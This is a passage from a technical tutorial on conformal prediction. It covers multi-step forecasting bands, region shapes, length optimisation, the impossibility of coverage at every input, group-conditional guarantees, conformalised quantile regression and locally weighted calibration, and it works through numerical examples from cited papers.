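*Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia, 2024) reports coverage and width for the two approaches. The researchers simulated 2,000 one-dimensional trajectories, used a quarter of them for calibration, and predicted one step at a time with a 90% target for the whole path. They scaled the data between −1 and 1, so the maximum width is 2. Their single score divides each step's error by a typical size for that step.

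| Steps | Union bound: width | Union bound: coverage | Single score: width | Single score: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.484 | 94.2% | 0.242 | 90.4% |
| 15 | 0.548 | 96.4% | 0.277 | 90.3% |
| 25 | 2.000 | 100.0% | 0.286 | 90.6% |
| 100 | 2.000 | 100.0% | 0.308 | 90.3% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison. At 25 steps, the union bound requires only 249 calibration trajectories to give a finite band, and there were 500. At 100 steps it requires 999, but the width was still 2.000 in another run with 2,500 trajectories. The jump to the full range therefore probably comes from the software used for the comparison, not the union bound.

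At 5 and 15 steps, the single score halved the band's width, mostly by missing the hard trajectories, the one in ten whose noise had ten times the variance of the others. A narrow band was enough because it could meet the 90% coverage target almost entirely with the easy trajectories. At 15 steps, the single-score band contained 99.5% of the easy trajectories but only 6.7% of the hard ones, while the union-bound band contained 63.2% of the hard ones. When Zhou and colleagues made 20% of the trajectories hard, the single-score band at 100 steps widened from 0.308 to 0.473 and covered half of the hard ones.

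Their own method adjusts the band as each trajectory unfolds. At 100 steps, when 10% of the trajectories were hard, the band had an average width of 0.163 and covered 65.6% of the hard ones, while the single score covered 6.0%. The method guarantees 90% coverage only on average over all trajectories.

### Modelling the dependence, or predicting only what the task needs

Another way to avoid the union bound is to estimate how the errors at different steps depend on each other. *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Sun and Yu, 2022) does this with a copula, a function that describes the dependence between several quantities separately from their individual distributions. The method uses half of the calibration trajectories to learn how large errors usually are at each step. It then uses the other half to search for the smallest cutoffs, one per step, such that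 enough trajectories have errors below the cutoff at every step.

Contrary to their theorem, cutoffs that meet this condition don't always give the requested coverage. Suppose the second half has nine trajectories, the errors at two steps are independent, and the target is 90%. All nine trajectories must lie within the cutoffs, so the smallest possible cutoffs are the largest error at each step. A new trajectory exceeds each cutoff with probability 1/10, so coverage is 0.9² = 81%. With 20 independent steps, it would be 12%. The shortfall is small if the calibration set is large compared with the number of steps.

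To restore the guarantee, the user can convert each error to its percentile among the first half's errors at the same step, take the highest percentile along the path as the trajectory's score, and calibrate that score on the second half.

Some tasks don't need a region for every step. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods for monitoring whether a system will meet a requirement, such as an aircraft staying above a certain altitude. The direct method predicts a single number for the whole path that measures how comfortably it meets the requirement. In the aircraft example, this is the smallest gap between the aircraft and the altitude limit. The method then calibrates a threshold for the difference between the predicted and actual gaps. If the predicted gap is larger than this threshold, the monitor can report, at the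 chosen confidence level, that the aircraft will stay above the limit. The indirect method first builds regions for all future positions and then works out the worst case inside them. The direct method avoids the union bound, but the user has to calibrate again for each new requirement.

### The score determines the shape

A position on the ground has two coordinates, so the choice between calibrating them separately or jointly arises even for a single time step. Calibrating them jointly, with the distance from the prediction as the score, gives a circular region, while calibrating each one separately gives a rectangle.

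*A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (Dheur, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) compared nine methods for predicting several outcomes at once. All nine have the usual marginal coverage guarantee, so they differ mainly in the shape and size of their regions. In one simulated example with two outcomes, the contours of the true distribution are circles whose size depends on the input. Methods that combine an interval for each outcome gave rectangles of about the right scale, but few outcomes fall in the corners.

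Regions built from two other scores closely followed the true contours. One score is the probability, according to the model, of outcomes at least as likely as y. The other uses a model that turns standard normal noise into predicted outcomes. It finds the noise that would have produced y and measures how far that noise is from the centre of the normal distribution. In a second example, where the outcomes formed two separate clusters, the rectangles and the noise-based regions each remained in one piece, so they included the gap between the clusters.

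A region with exactly the intended coverage can still be much larger than necessary if its shape doesn't fit the distribution of outcomes. For two independent, normally distributed outcomes with standard deviation 1, the smallest region with 80% coverage is a circle of area 10.1. A square with the same coverage has an area of 10.5, only 4% more. If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.9, the smallest region is a narrow ellipse of area 4.4, while the square needs 8.3, nearly twice as much.

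The theoretically best score depends on the unknown density of the outcomes, and there is no general rule for choosing a score in practice, as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*.

### Minimising the average length

In *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani keep the model and the score but let the threshold vary with the input to make the regions as short as possible on average. Their introductory example has one input between −1 and 1, and the outcome is noisier when the input is negative. Suppose negative and positive inputs are equally common, the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and the target is 90% marginal coverage. The table compares three valid ways to set the threshold.

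| Choice | Margin, quiet half | Margin, noisy half | Coverage, quiet half | Coverage, noisy half | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same margin everywhere | 2.61 | 2.61 | 99.1% | 80.9% | 5.23 |
| Shortest average | 1.89 | 2.95 | 94.1% | 85.9% | 4.83 |
| 90% in each half | 1.64 | 3.29 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 4.93 |

In large samples, split conformal prediction with the absolute error gives the intervals in the first row. Its margin is wider than necessary in the quiet half, where the outer parts of the interval contain almost no outcomes. Moving some of that length to the noisy half gains more coverage than it loses, until the probability density is the same at the ends of both intervals. The second row shows this point, where the average length is shortest. Requiring equal coverage in both halves makes the average only about 2% longer.

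For general problems, Kiyani and colleagues minimise the average length subject to a coverage constraint. They split this into two nested steps. The inner step finds the best regions for a given weight on coverage, and the outer step adjusts the weight until coverage is correct. They prove that, with unlimited data and a continuous outcome distribution, the solution has the shortest possible average length. For marginal coverage, the solution includes all outcomes whose density given the input exceeds one fixed value. The same framework can also require correct coverage for chosen groups of inputs.

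With finite data, the guarantee is weaker. The method searches for a threshold function h(x) within a limited class, such as neural networks, and includes every outcome whose score is at most h(x). The score and this class limit how short the regions can be, and coverage is correct only up to an error that depends on the sample size. A user who needs the exact marginal guarantee could learn h on one part of the data, use s(x, y) − h(x) as a new score, and calibrate it on fresh cases. This leaves less data for learning h and may make the regions slightly longer.

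Choosing the method with the smallest average region can also work poorly for noisy inputs. One method in the comparison by Dheur and colleagues uses a single density threshold for all inputs. At coverage levels of 20% and 40%, its region for the noisiest input shown was empty, because the predicted density never reached the threshold.

### When a wide region is not conservative

Wide intervals are also a problem in drug discovery, where researchers predict how strongly a compound acts on a protein, usually on a logarithmic scale where one unit is a tenfold difference in concentration. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender (2019), in *Concepts and Applications of Conformal Prediction in Computational Drug Discovery*, warn that a valid method may not help with decisions if its intervals span several units. An interval three units long covers a thousandfold range of concentrations. According to their review,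 researchers in 2019 commonly chose 80% confidence as a compromise between coverage and length. If the errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval is about 35% shorter than a 95% one.

Such intervals may be wide even when the calibration is not at fault. If repeated laboratory measurements of the same compound vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, even a perfect model would need 80% intervals about 1.3 units long. If the model's prediction errors, including this measurement noise, have a standard deviation of 1 unit, the intervals must be about 2.6 units long, and only a better model could shorten them.

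Some uncertainty exists when the user makes a prediction but disappears later. In the robot experiment by Lindemann and colleagues, the circles for distant time steps were large because nobody could yet tell where the pedestrians would go. A robot that followed its first plan to the end averaged 414 on a measure that penalises high speeds (lower is better), while one that updated its predictions and plan at every step averaged 367 with the same 95% guarantee.

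To find out whether calibration is making the regions too large, the user can first measure coverage on fresh cases. If coverage is well above the target, as with the union bound, the regions can shrink without any change to the model. If it is on target, the user can try another score with the same model and data, so that any difference in size comes from the score. The user should also check which cases the smaller regions miss, since missing most of the hard cases may be what lowers the average size.

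## Why no method can promise coverage at every input

A method can have correct marginal coverage and still make most of its errors on one kind of input, as the delivery firm's method did on mountain trips. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. A doctor uses a patient's age, family history and symptoms to predict that a drug will lower the patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. Such predictions could have 95% marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

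Suppose the target is 90% coverage and 10% of the clinic's patients are under 25. If the intervals are correct for all the other patients, the marginal guarantee holds even when every interval for a patient under 25 is wrong.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, measured a milder imbalance on 4,601 emails, some of them spam. Each test used 999 emails for calibration and 1,000 for testing, at 95% confidence. The error rate averaged 5.75% over eight random splits, but it was 6.70% for emails with few dollar signs and 2.86% for those with many. It was also higher for spam (9.06%) than for ordinary email (3.64%). Calibrating spam and ordinary email separately brought their error rates to 5.15% and 5.10%.

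Coverage can vary with the input even when the input contains no information about the outcome. In an example from *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012), the input and outcome are independent standard normal variables. The smallest set of input–outcome pairs with 90% probability is a disc of radius 2.15 centred at the origin. A user who predicts with this disc gets, for each input x, the outcomes y for which (x, y) lies inside it. Coverage is 97% at x = 0, 56% at x = 2, and 0% for inputs more than 2.15 from zero. The interval from −1.64 to 1.64 would have 90% coverage at every input.

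### The impossibility theorem

A method has input-conditional coverage for every distribution if

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(x) | Xₙ₊₁ = x) ≥ 1 − α

for all distributions of the data and almost every input x. ("Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero.) The probability still averages over the labelled data sets that the user might have drawn.

Vovk, and also Lei and Wasserman, showed that no useful method can guarantee coverage at every input when inputs vary continuously. In Barber and colleagues' version of the theorem, the regions of any method with this guarantee have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability. An exact body weight on a continuous scale has zero probability, unlike "male, blood group A", which can be expected to come up again. The theorem applies however well behaved the data are, because the guarantee must hold for every other distribution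 too.

Suppose the doctor has records of 1,000 patients and a method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input. Take a neighbourhood around one input that contains only one patient in a million. Suppose also that the method returns intervals no longer than 20 mmHg for patients in this neighbourhood in 20% of data sets.

1. Change the distribution of outcomes inside the neighbourhood, and nowhere else, so that they are spread evenly from −10,000 to 10,000. No drug could do this, but the guarantee has to hold for every distribution.
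2. The 1,000 records include a patient from the neighbourhood with probability at most 0.1%. If they include none, the change has left no trace in the data, and the method returns the same intervals as before. Short intervals therefore still occur in at least 19.9% of data sets.
3. An interval of 20 mmHg contains at most 0.1% of the new outcomes. The method therefore misses the outcome with a probability of more than 19%, although it promised at most 10%.

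The same argument works for any finite length in place of 20 mmHg if we choose a smaller neighbourhood and a wider spread of outcomes. It shows that the region can be shorter than that length in at most 10% of data sets. The region must therefore be infinitely long in at least 90% of data sets, so its expected length is infinite.

This 90% comes from Vovk's version of the theorem. Lei and Wasserman state that the regions near such an input have unbounded length with probability one, but they treat coverage in the proof as if it held for each data set separately. Their statement can fail when coverage only has to hold on average over data sets. For example, a method could return no outcomes if the first patient in the records had the largest outcome, and every possible outcome otherwise. With ten or more independent records, the probability that the first patient had the largest outcome is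 at most 10%, so the method has 90% coverage at every input even though its regions are sometimes empty.

Tibshirani and colleagues give a shorter proof that changes the distribution at a single input. A sample from a continuous distribution never lands exactly on that input, so the data have the same distribution before and after the change. (This version requires coverage at every input, because "almost every" would allow the method to fail at a single one.)

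The proof also covers outcomes with a limited range, where the region's expected size must be at least 1 − α times the size of the range. If changes in blood pressure span at most 150 mmHg, a method with 90% coverage at every input needs intervals of at least 135 mmHg on average. With ten possible diagnoses, its regions must contain at least nine on average. A doctor could do equally well without any data by listing all ten diagnoses with probability 90% and none otherwise.

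### Asking only about large groups

Patients might accept unreliable predictions for a few very rare combinations of features. Barber and colleagues therefore consider a weaker requirement, that average coverage be at least 1 − α within every group of inputs that has probability at least δ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, average coverage must be at least 95% in every group that contains at least a tenth of all patients.

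An easy way to get 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population is to ask for marginal coverage of 1 − αδ, or 99.5%. Only 0.5% of patients then get a wrong interval. Even if all of them belong to the same tenth of the population, the error rate in that group is 0.5%/10% = 5%. But with normally distributed errors, a 99.5% interval is 43% longer than a 95% one. A finite interval also requires 199 calibration cases instead of 19. Protecting groups of 1% requires 99.95% marginal coverage, 1,999 calibration cases and intervals 78% longer than the 95% ones.

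Barber and colleagues prove that, when inputs vary continuously, no method can do essentially better. Because the requirement covers every group, including groups nobody could have named beforehand, they can extend it from groups defined by inputs to groups defined by inputs and outcomes together.

Suppose a method promises 95% coverage at every input, and consider the tenth of patients whose outcomes it is most likely to miss. Draw a billion of these hard cases and a billion other patients to form a new population, weighted so that the hard cases again make up a tenth. No two people in it have exactly the same features, so features alone identify the hard cases, and the method must cover 95% of them. But a sample of 1,000 patients from this population looks just like one from the original, because the chance of drawing the same person twice is at most about 0.1%. The method must therefore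 also cover about 95% of the hard cases in the original population, and drawing more patients for the new population removes the remaining error.

A region that does not depend on the data can miss at most 0.5% of all patients. If it missed more than a tenth of them, a group consisting only of missed patients would have zero coverage. It must therefore miss fewer, and all the misses lie within the hardest tenth. At most 5% of that tenth can be misses, which is 0.5% of all patients.

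If regions can depend on chance, a method can also meet the requirement by sometimes returning the empty set, which complicates the result. For any number c between 0 and 1, the user can take a region with marginal coverage 1 − cαδ, report it with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα), and report the empty set otherwise. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this gives the following options.

| c | Chance of reporting a region | Marginal coverage of that region |
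|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 99.75% |
| 0 | 95% | 100% |

Each option covers 95% of every group that contains at least a tenth of the population. With c = 0.5, for example, the reported region misses at most 2.5% of such a group, and 97.4% × 97.5% = 95%. The theorem states that the expected length of any valid method is at least the smallest value, over all c, of

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ),

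where L(p) is the shortest average length with marginal coverage p that someone who knew the distribution could achieve.

The c that gives the smallest value depends on the distribution. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ at every input, c = 1 gives the smallest value, and the bound is 5.6σ, compared with 3.9σ for an ordinary 95% interval. If the outcomes are spread evenly over a range of width W, always reporting 99.5% of the range gives a length of 0.995W, while reporting the whole range 95% of the time and an empty region otherwise gives an average length of 0.95W. The bound has to allow for such random methods because they satisfy the requirement, even though an empty region doesn't help the patient who gets it.

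### How many groups are too many

A patient has little reason to care about coverage over an arbitrary collection of very different people. Barber and colleagues therefore require coverage only over a chosen class of groups, such as all sets of patients within some distance of a given patient.

Their algorithm is a variant of split conformal prediction. For a new input, it finds the groups in the class that contain the input and have enough calibration cases, computes a threshold for each, and uses the largest. Suppose a 34-year-old woman belongs to three groups: all patients, with a threshold of 9 mmHg; women, with 11; and people in their thirties, with 8. Her interval is the prediction plus or minus 11 mmHg. With 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, the algorithm sets the minimum group size at 63 calibration cases instead of 100, so that it rarely omits a group that is large enough in the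 population but happens to be small in the sample.

This gives the required coverage for any class of groups, but if the class is very rich, nearly every patient belongs to some group with a very large threshold, and the intervals become too long to use. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. For age ranges it is 2, because a range can contain both, either one or neither of two patients of different ages, but no range contains the youngest and oldest of three without the one in between. In a space of d features, the VC dimension is d + 1 for balls and also for groups that consist of everyone on one side of a linear cutoff.

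They prove a result at each extreme. If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of labelled cases, the earlier lower bound on length applies again. With 100 cases, this happens for balls in 201 or more dimensions. (The theorem needs almost every set of 2n + 2 points to have the property, which is true of balls, and it concerns methods whose coverage holds for all exchangeable data. For coverage under independent draws only, they could prove the bound only when the VC dimension is much larger than n².)

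If the VC dimension is well below δn/(log n)², where n now counts only the calibration cases, the thresholds are close to those the algorithm would produce from the true distribution. For δ = 0.1, this quantity is about 2 with 1,000 calibration cases and about 12 with 10,000. The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so these numbers don't determine how much data is enough, but they suggest that classes of groups should be simple.

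The intervals approach the shortest possible length if the errors also have the same symmetric distribution at every input and the model becomes accurate as its training data grow. Under those conditions, ordinary split conformal intervals would already have nearly even coverage. The restricted guarantee adds protection in case the conditions are false, with little extra length if they hold.

The largest threshold can be hard to find because a class may contain infinitely many groups. Barber and colleagues leave open how to compute the threshold efficiently. Conditional conformal prediction, covered in a later section, is a practical method for chosen groups and weightings.

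### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a promise that holds for all distributions, but a method can still have good coverage at every input for the user's actual distribution. For example, if prediction errors are equally variable everywhere, the plain interval f(x) ± q has the same coverage at every input. But the user can't be certain of such coverage without an assumption about the data.

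The theorem does not apply to inputs that repeat, because the user can calibrate separately on the cases that share each input, as the delivery firm could for its two kinds of road. Vovk suggests that a typical category should have at least about 100 cases, which is difficult to achieve with many features. Ten yes-or-no questions already define 1,024 inputs, so 100 cases for each would require more than 100,000 calibration cases, even if all the inputs were equally common.

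Strong assumptions about the data can also make coverage at every input possible. Tibshirani and colleagues cite the standard prediction interval for least squares. If the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normal noise with constant variance, this interval has exactly 1 − α coverage at every input, including inputs that never occurred in the data. Under these assumptions, every old case provides information about every new input. The impossibility proof fails because changing the outcomes in only one small neighbourhood would violate the model.

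A weaker assumption is that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the input. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into small cells and calibrate within each one, which guarantees average coverage in each cell even without smoothness. As the sample grows, the cells can shrink while the number of cases in each still increases. If the distribution is smooth enough, coverage at every input then approaches the target.

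This can require a great deal of data. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) considers a method that gives more weight to calibration cases near the new input. With d features, its coverage error at a given input shrinks in proportion to

(log n/n)^(s/(2s + d)),

where s is the degree of smoothness. For s = 1, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 8 times as much data with one feature and about 4,000 times as much with ten. The paper keeps marginal calibration as its main method because that also works with many features. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) similarly bounds the coverage at one input for regions calibrated on its nearest neighbours, but only under regularity conditions near that input.

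### Limits on how unevenly the errors fall

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, propose a target between marginal and input-conditional coverage. Let e(x) be the error rate at input x for the labelled data in hand. Marginal coverage limits the average of e(X). They limit an average that gives more weight to large errors, mainly

√𝔼[e(X)²] ≤ α.

If every patient has an error rate of 10%, this quantity is 10%. If a tenth of patients always get a wrong interval and the rest never do, it rises to √0.1, or about 32%, although the marginal error rate is the same. Limiting the quantity to 10% means that a group with zero coverage could make up at most 1% of patients. It also implies that coverage, averaged over data sets, is at least 80% for at least three quarters of inputs. A 90% marginal guarantee implies this for only half of inputs.

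Their method guarantees such a limit exactly, for any sample size and distribution, but only for weighted averages of the error rate, such as an average over patients similar to x, rather than for e(x) itself. These averages can hide a small group of patients with very poor coverage. In simulations and on data about abalone, a type of shellfish, the method also controlled the error rate at individual inputs well. Where ordinary conformal prediction already had even coverage, the method's regions were about the same size as the ordinary ones.

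A user can also control the unsmoothed quantity by asking for 99% marginal coverage. The error rate e(X) is never more than 1, so e(X)² is never larger than e(X), and the average of e(X)² is at most 1%. However, this is the same kind of shortcut as the 99.5% intervals above, and with normal errors it makes the intervals 57% longer than 90% intervals.

Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, examines what marginal coverage implies about individual inputs. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct" and refers to guarantees that may fail with a small, stated probability.) For any δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. At 95% confidence, taking δ = 0.2 shows that at least four inputs in five have coverage of at least 75%. If more than a fifth of inputs had coverage below 75%, their errors alone would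 raise the overall error rate above 0.2 × 25% = 5%.

The bound holds for any marginally valid method and any distribution. It doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it weakens as the share of inputs grows. It guarantees 50% coverage for 90% of inputs, but no coverage when the share is raised to 95%. A patient also can't use it to find out whether they are among the exceptions.

Colombo derives a second bound from Cantelli's inequality, which uses the variance of coverage across inputs. If this variance is unknown, the second bound is no better than the first whenever either gives a positive coverage level. The second bound helps when coverage is known to vary little. For example, at 95% confidence, if the standard deviation of coverage across inputs is 5 percentage points, coverage is at least 85% for four inputs in five.

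The variance in coverage is hard to measure, though. Colombo estimates coverage at each input as the share of its nearest neighbours that the method covers. On crime data from 1,994 communities, the stated rule gives five neighbours. Even if true coverage were 95% everywhere, shares based on five cases would have a variance of 0.95 × 0.05/5 = 0.0095 by chance. The variances reported for four conformal methods on these data ranged from 0.007 to 0.010, so they are not evidence that any method had uneven coverage, or that one had more even coverage than another. The paper gives a correction for sampling error, but with about 250 evaluation cases and 99% assurance, the corrected bound is negative for four inputs in five.

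### Misreadings in medicine

*Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, criticises medical papers that describe marginal coverage as if it applied to each patient. Its main example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, which argues that clinical AI systems should report their uncertainty so that doctors know when to call in a human expert. The commentary starts from the need to "provide reliable advice for all individual patients" and recommends conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty".

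The 95% attached to a patient's list of diagnoses is an average over all patients. It is easy to mistake it for the coverage for that particular patient, because the region depends on the patient's own features. One patient can get a list with a single diagnosis and another a list with five, both with the same 95% attached.

Jessica also describes the opposite mistake, made in some sceptical papers, of rejecting conformal prediction altogether for medical decisions because it can be unreliable for subgroups of patients. That criticism applies to the simplest split method, but other versions guarantee coverage for each diagnosis or for groups of patients chosen in advance.

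## Conformalised quantile regression and local weighting: regions that adapt without a guarantee for each input

An interval based on absolute errors has the same width for every input, so its coverage varies when some outcomes are harder to predict. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation that makes this variation easy to calculate. The input x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the outcome is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 + |x| + x², so the noise grows towards both edges. If the model correctly predicts zero everywhere and the calibration set is large, a 90% split conformal interval runs from −2.40 to 2.40.

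| Input | Standard deviation | Coverage of ±2.40 | Margin needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | over 99.9% | 0.82 |
| ±0.5 | 1.25 | 94.5% | 2.06 |
| ±0.75 | 1.81 | 81.5% | 2.98 |
| ±1 | 2.50 | 66.3% | 4.11 |

The margins in the last column would also shorten the average interval from 4.80 to 4.39. The user can get closer to these margins by changing the score so that errors at different inputs become comparable, or by changing the calibration so that the threshold depends on the input.

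### Dividing the error by its expected size

The older way to change the score is to train another model g(x) that predicts how large the error will be, and to use

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / g(x).

The interval is then f(x) ± q·g(x). In the simulation, if g(x) is the true standard deviation, q is 1.645 and coverage is 90% at every input. If g(x) is half the true value everywhere, all scores and q double, and the intervals stay the same. Calibration therefore corrects an underestimate that is by the same factor at every input, but not one that is worse for some inputs than for others. Marginal coverage holds in both cases, because g comes from the training set alone.

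Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, point out that g is trained on the errors f makes on its own training cases, and f was fitted to make those errors small. A large neural network can reduce them almost to zero, which leaves little information about where new predictions will be poor. Users often add a constant to g(x) to keep the scores stable, but this also makes the intervals more similar in width.

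A very small g(x) can also distort the results. Guan (2021), in *Localized Conformal Prediction*, predicted comment counts for Facebook posts on two data sets at 95% confidence. With scaled errors, the average interval was more than 100 units long because a few posts had enormous intervals, while constant-width intervals were about 1.1 units long. When the small share of posts for which at least one compared method gave an infinite interval was excluded, the averages for scaled errors were 0.95 and 0.87.

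Romano and colleagues also object that scaling lengthens the intervals when the noise is constant, but this matters less. In Guan's simulation with constant noise, the plain intervals averaged 3.88 in length, and those from all the adaptive methods averaged between 3.89 and 3.93.

### Conformalised quantile regression

Romano and colleagues estimate the ends of the interval directly rather than from training errors. Quantile regression fits a curve that a chosen share of outcomes should fall below. To estimate the 95th percentile, it applies a penalty of 0.95 for each unit an outcome lies above the curve and 0.05 for each unit below. The total penalty is smallest when about 5% of outcomes lie above the curve. For 90% confidence, the user fits one curve, l(x), for the 5th percentile and another, u(x), for the 95th.

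The interval from l(x) to u(x) adapts to the noise but has no finite-sample guarantee. Conformalised quantile regression, or CQR, calibrates it with the score

s(x, y) = max(l(x) − y, y − u(x)).

The score is the distance from y to the nearer end of the interval from l(x) to u(x), negative if y is inside. If q is the usual threshold from the calibration scores, the final interval runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q.

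Suppose the delivery firm wants 80% confidence and fits curves for the 10th and 90th percentiles. For a trip with limits of 28 and 34 minutes, a duration of 35 has a score of max(−7, 1) = 1, and a duration of 30 has a score of max(−2, −4) = −2. If the nine calibration scores are −2.1, −1.6, −1.2, −0.9, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0.5 and 1.8, the eighth smallest is 0.5, so the firm widens every interval by half a minute at each end. A city trip with limits of 29 and 33 minutes gets 28.5 to 33.5, and a mountain trip with limits of 40 and 60 gets 39.5 to 60.5. If the eighth score had been −0.2, the firm would have shortened every interval by 0.2 minutes at each end.

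The rank proof applies to any score, including this one, so marginal coverage is at least 1 − α however poor the quantile curves are. But the correction q is the same number of minutes for every trip, so it cannot fix limits that are two minutes too wide at each end in the city and two minutes too narrow at each end in the mountains. How even the coverage is across trips therefore depends on the quantile models.

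The original experiment used 11 data sets, including medical spending, bike rentals, protein structure, the strength of concrete and comments on blogs and Facebook. Romano and colleagues repeated each test on 20 random splits, aiming for 90% coverage and reserving half of the training cases for calibration. They divided the outcomes by their mean absolute value, so an interval length of 1 equals the average size of an outcome.

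| Method | Length, random forests | Coverage, random forests | Length, neural networks | Coverage, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 2.24 | 89.99% | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Scaled error | 1.82 | 89.95% | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| CQR | 1.41 | 90.33% | 1.40 | 90.05% |
| Quantile models, not calibrated | 2.23 | 92.62% | 1.49 | 88.51% |

CQR gave shorter intervals than both other conformal scores on ten of the 11 data sets. It also beat the uncalibrated quantile models, although they could train on all the cases. One reason is that negative scores let CQR shorten intervals that are too wide. Romano and colleagues also used cross-validation to tune the percentiles of CQR's quantile models, but not those of the uncalibrated versions.

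A variant corrects each end of the interval separately, so that the probabilities of an outcome falling below it and above it are at most 5% each. This raised the average length to 1.57 for random forests and 1.58 for neural networks.

These results concern average length and marginal coverage, so they are only indirect evidence about coverage at particular inputs. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) prove under additional assumptions that CQR is asymptotically efficient, meaning that its intervals approach the best possible length as the sample grows.

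### Why the quantile models belong to one confidence level

A user who moves from 90% to 50% confidence needs curves for the 25th and 75th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th. Keeping the old curves and taking a lower-ranked score preserves marginal coverage, because the guarantee holds for any pair of curves, but the resulting regions can still be poor.

In the simulation above, the perfect 90% curves are 1.645 standard deviations either side of zero. To bring average coverage down to 50%, calibration moves both ends inwards by about 1.0 at every input. At x = 0 the margin is only 0.82 before calibration, so the region becomes empty. At x = ±1 the margin falls from 4.11 to 3.11 and coverage is still 79%. Refitting the curves for the 50% level would give 50% coverage at all three inputs. The scaled error does not have this problem, at least when the noise has the same shape everywhere,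 because its correction multiplies the margin.

### Calibrating on nearby cases

The other remedy keeps the score and changes the threshold. A kernel H(x, x′) measures how close two inputs are. A box kernel, for example, equals 1 if they are within a distance h and 0 otherwise, while a Gaussian kernel falls off smoothly as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2h²). The number h is the bandwidth. Each case gets the weight

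wᵢ = H(Xᵢ, Xₙ₊₁) / Σⱼ H(Xⱼ, Xₙ₊₁),

where the sum includes the new case. The threshold is the smallest score at which the weights of the calibration cases with scores up to that value add up to at least 1 − α. If they never do, the threshold is infinite. With equal weights, this is the ordinary split method.

This simple method does not even guarantee marginal coverage. Guan constructs a counterexample, which can be restated in terms of deliveries. Of every 29 trips, nine stay in town and always take exactly as long as predicted. The other 20 go to 20 villages, one to each, and their errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1 minute. Each village is close to the town but far from the other villages. Nine tenths of the trips near any village are therefore town trips with no error, so the local 90% threshold is almost zero and the method misses nearly every village trip. In large samples, its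 coverage is 9/29, or 31%.

Guan's correction changes the level used to set the local threshold. It gives every case, including the new one with its candidate outcome, a local rank, which is the weighted share of cases around it with lower scores. A candidate stays in the region unless its local rank is in the highest fraction α of the n + 1 ranks. In the example, this raises the local level from 90% to about 98.6%. Town trips are then always covered and village trips are covered 85.5% of the time, so coverage over all trips is 90%.

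Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, show that this localised method is full conformal prediction with the local rank as the score. This explains why marginal coverage holds for any sample size and why no stronger guarantee follows automatically. Guan gives an algorithm that avoids a new calculation of the corrected level for each candidate outcome. It takes on the order of n log n steps per new input, once the kernel values and their running sums for the calibration cases are known.

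On four real data sets, Guan compared average lengths at 95% confidence, using only cases for which every method gave a finite interval.

| Data | Absolute error | Absolute error, localised | CQR | CQR, localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 3.03 | 2.82 | 2.65 | 2.64 |
| Concrete | 1.52 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Facebook, first set | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Facebook, second set | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

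Localising helped the absolute error on all four but made almost no difference to CQR. Up to 3% of the localised intervals were infinite, and the table leaves those cases out. An infinite interval means that the calibration set contains too few similar cases. Guan thinks whether infinite intervals are a drawback depends on the user's needs.

### A random centre

Hore and Barber replace the correction with a random draw. For each new input Xₙ₊₁, their method draws a nearby point X̃, using the kernel as the probability density, and weights the calibration cases by their closeness to X̃ instead of to Xₙ₊₁. With a box kernel, this is ordinary split conformal prediction on the cases in a randomly placed neighbourhood that contains the new input.

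Drawing X̃ makes the weights correct because, once X̃ is known, the new input is distributed like the calibration inputs reweighted by their closeness to X̃. This is a distribution shift with known weights, so the weighted method of Tibshirani and colleagues gives at least 1 − α coverage for every X̃, and averaging over X̃ gives marginal coverage. If the kernel is centred on the new input instead, the threshold is right for another case drawn from near that input, and that case may be easier to predict than the new one, as the town trips were.

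There is also an explicit guarantee for groups that nobody has to name in advance. For any set B of inputs and any distance ε, coverage within B is at least

1 − α − [P(‖X − X̃‖ > ε) + P(X lies in B, within 2ε of its edge)] / P(X ∈ B).

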